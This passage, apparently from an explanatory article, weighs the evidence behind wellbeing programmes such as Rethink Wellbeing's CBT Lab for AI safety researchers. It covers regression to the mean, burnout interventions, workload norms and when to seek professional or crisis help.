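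A commenter on the 2023 results worried that participants would feel they had to show an increase in productivity. Rethink Wellbeing replied by quoting its programme manager's earlier response to a similar concern. She had written that the sessions don't emphasise productivity, because obsessing about impact often does harm, and that the organisation mentions it in advertising to attract people who care about it. That is a sensible way to run the groups, but participants who joined after reading about extra hours know that the organisers hope they will report an increase in productivity.

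Rethink Wellbeing also claims improvements comparable to one-to-one therapy. In *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025), 6,624 adults treated at 29 German outpatient clinics improved by about 0.75 to 0.95 standard deviations. CBT Lab participants' mental health burden, a combination of several symptom scores, fell by 0.46 to 0.53 standard deviations. That is a little over half as much, although people with milder symptoms have less room to improve. Both figures include any improvement that would have happened without treatment, so comparing them can't establish whether the two work equally well.

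### How people improve without treatment

Imagine 300 people whose depression scores go up and down at random. In any month 100 of them score 3, 100 score 6 and 100 score 9, and each person's long-run average is 6. People are more likely to look for help in a bad month, so 40 of those scoring 9 enrol in a programme, along with 15 of those scoring 6 and 5 of those scoring 3. Their average score on enrolment is

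(40 × 9 + 15 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 60 = 7.75

Twelve weeks later, each of the 60 people is equally likely to be having a good, middling or bad month, so their average symptom score is 6. This is a 23% fall even if the programme did nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

The CBT Lab's participants improved by 22 to 28%. The example uses invented numbers to show that a useless programme could produce similar results, which doesn't mean this one is useless. Repeating the programme every year doesn't solve the problem, because people who enrol at a low point will tend to improve each time. With a control group, the organisers could measure how much people improve without help and credit the programme only with the improvement beyond that.

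People often recover without treatment. *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (Whiteford and colleagues, 2013) calculated that 23% of adults with untreated depression recover within three months. Trimpop and colleagues (2026) tested two online programmes, one on emotion regulation and one on resilience, with people who were waiting for psychotherapy. Both groups improved, but so did the people who only waited. The emotion regulation programme had a small additional benefit, but overall the programmes did not seem to work better than waiting.

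Rethink Wellbeing could run the missing randomised trial without turning anyone away. It would randomly assign half its applicants to start immediately and half to start three months later, then compare the two groups before the second group started. It would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation. About 150 people joined its various programmes in 2024. If the true benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, which is quite possible once natural recovery is subtracted, it would need about 175 people in each group and would have to combine participants from several years.

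### Trials of similar programmes

The evidence is better for the methods the CBT Lab uses. *Effectiveness and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavior Therapy Delivery Formats in Adults With Depression* (Cuijpers, Noma and colleagues, 2019) combined 155 trials with 15,191 participants. Individual therapy, group therapy, telephone therapy and guided self-help had similar effects, reducing depression by about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations compared with usual care and by 0.9 to 1.0 compared with a waiting list. Unguided self-help worked less well. People were more likely to stay in individual or group therapy than in guided self-help.

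These results give a reason to expect some benefit from the CBT Lab, which has both a guide and a group. But they come from people with depression, and many CBT Lab participants have milder problems. The guides in such trials have also often had more clinical training than a volunteer.

Peer support has fewer trials behind it. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2011) found that it reduced depression by about 0.6 standard deviations more than usual care did, in seven trials with 869 people. Seven other trials found no clear difference between peer support and group CBT, but they included only 301 people in total and could easily have missed one. Peer support and group CBT may also offer different things. In *Increasing the Therapeutic Dosage by Combining Cognitive Behavior Group Therapy*, patients reported discussing similar topics in a guided self-help group and a therapist-led one, but they described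 more relaxed chatting in the self-help group and more learning of new behaviour in the therapist-led one. A lonely fellow might get what she needs from the chatting, while someone who can't stop checking her code would probably gain more from structured practice.

The CBT Lab is reasonable to try for someone with mild symptoms. It is cheap, few people drop out, and good evidence from other settings supports its techniques. However, participants may not gain an extra working day a week.

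### Treating the worker or changing the job

When researchers have too much to do, changing their work may help more than teaching them breathing exercises, judging by studies of doctors. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti et al., 2017) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,550 doctors. Programmes that treated individuals, such as mindfulness or communication training, reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations. Programmes that changed the organisation, such as by altering schedules or workload, reduced it by 0.45. The average doctor was less burnt out than about 57% of the comparison group after an individual programme, and than about 67% after an organisational one.

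Office workers get a lot of individual wellbeing support, but there is little evidence that it works. William Fleming (2024) compared British workers at 233 organisations and found that those who had used resilience training, wellbeing apps and similar programmes were generally no better off than colleagues who hadn't. Stressed people may be more likely to sign up, which could hide a benefit.

The trial closest to AI safety studied 867 IT workers at a large American company (Moen et al., 2016). Some teams, chosen at random, gained more control over when and where they worked, and their managers learned to support their lives outside work. Over a year, this reduced burnout, stress and distress among people who had joined the study before the company announced a merger, but had little effect on those who joined afterward. A supportive manager may likewise do little for an AI safety fellow whose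 funding ends next month.

People in AI safety have proposed several norms for employers and programmes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Some of the best evidence supports clear expectations and reliable managers. The Generator Residency participant saw junior people struggle with senior colleagues who were excellent in an emergency but communicated poorly and forgot routine promises. Juniors who have to guess what their manager wants lose time and worry. The IT trial supports better management in general, though it also gave workers more freedom. The benefit of training managers in mental health looks less certain. In an Australian fire service, Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2017) gave some managers four hours of this training. Their employees' work-related sick leave fell from 1.56% to 1.28% of working time, while the comparison group's rose from 0.95% to 1.23%. The difference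 in trends favours the training, but the two groups ended almost level, so regression to the mean may explain part of the difference.

There is also promising evidence for shorter hours. Fan and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. After six months, burnout had fallen more among these employees than among those at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. But the organisations had volunteered, and employees who liked their free day had a reason to report that the experiment was working.

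Fellowships often involve long hours. A MATS fellow from early 2026 estimated that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some more at the weekend. The fellow found this surprisingly sustainable because the programme handled meals, housing and errands. A commenter doubted that anybody could keep it up for years, and thought that people working so intensely might stop asking whether the work was worth doing. Working this hard is defensible for twelve weeks with a fixed end date, but newcomers may mistake it for the field's normal pace and carry on in a job without that support. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing the prestige of long hours reduces burnout. Employers can still easily remove that prestige by praising results and not expecting replies late at night.

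De Bloom and colleagues combined seven studies in *Do we recover from vacation?* (2009) and found that people felt better on holiday but lost most of the benefit soon after going back to work. A yearly holiday can't make up for evenings and weekends without rest.

Longer contracts address job insecurity, a well-established risk to mental health. Kim and von dem Knesebeck (2016) combined studies that followed workers over time, and found that those who felt insecure in their jobs had about 29% higher odds of later depressive symptoms. The studies were observational, so some of the link may arise because pessimistic people both feel less secure and become depressed more often. Most MATS fellows receive an extension of up to a year, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. The 2026 fellow thought this gave people time to look for a suitable job instead of taking the first well-paid one that would make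 AI more powerful. The extension mostly postpones the insecurity, but a year is much easier to plan around than twelve weeks.

No trial seems to have tested whether people do better when they can leave without shame. Reducing that shame is still worthwhile, because someone who expects her friends to treat her as a deserter may stay in a job that is making her ill. A programme could invite former members who now do other work to its social events. One commenter on the August post suggested that before starting a job, people write down how they will recognise burnout, what hours they will keep and when they will take a break, then share this with their manager. Asking for a break would be easier if both of them had already agreed to it.

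### When to see a professional

A person needs help the same day if they have thoughts of suicide or self-harm, hear or see things that other people don't, or suddenly develop convictions that alarm those who know them well. The same is true if they sleep very little for several nights while feeling full of energy, which can be the start of mania. People can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. If someone is in immediate danger, the emergency services are the right contact.

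People should see a doctor or therapist soon if they have felt low or lost interest in things for most of the day, nearly every day, for two weeks. The same applies if they have repeated panic attacks, can't work or look after themselves, need alcohol or drugs to get through the day, or spend an hour or more a day on checking or other rituals they can't stop. Worry that has disrupted their lives for weeks is reason enough, even if it hasn't met the six-month criterion for an anxiety disorder. If they stay exhausted after proper rest, a doctor can check for physical causes such as anaemia, thyroid disease or sleep apnoea.

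Community programmes can't replace this care. The 2024 CBT Lab study excluded people in acute crisis. The depression questionnaire it used omits the longer version's question about suicidal thoughts, so a low score can't rule them out.

A person who believes AI may kill everyone can still have a depression that treatment would relieve. She can tell a doctor about her sleep, appetite, mood and concentration, how long they have been bad and what she can no longer do, without having to persuade the doctor about AI. If she is too ill to arrange an appointment, a friend can arrange it and go with her.

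Colleagues often notice first that someone is struggling but say nothing for fear of making things worse. They can ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. Studies have found no sign that asking gives people the idea. If the person says yes, someone should stay with them until professional help is in place.
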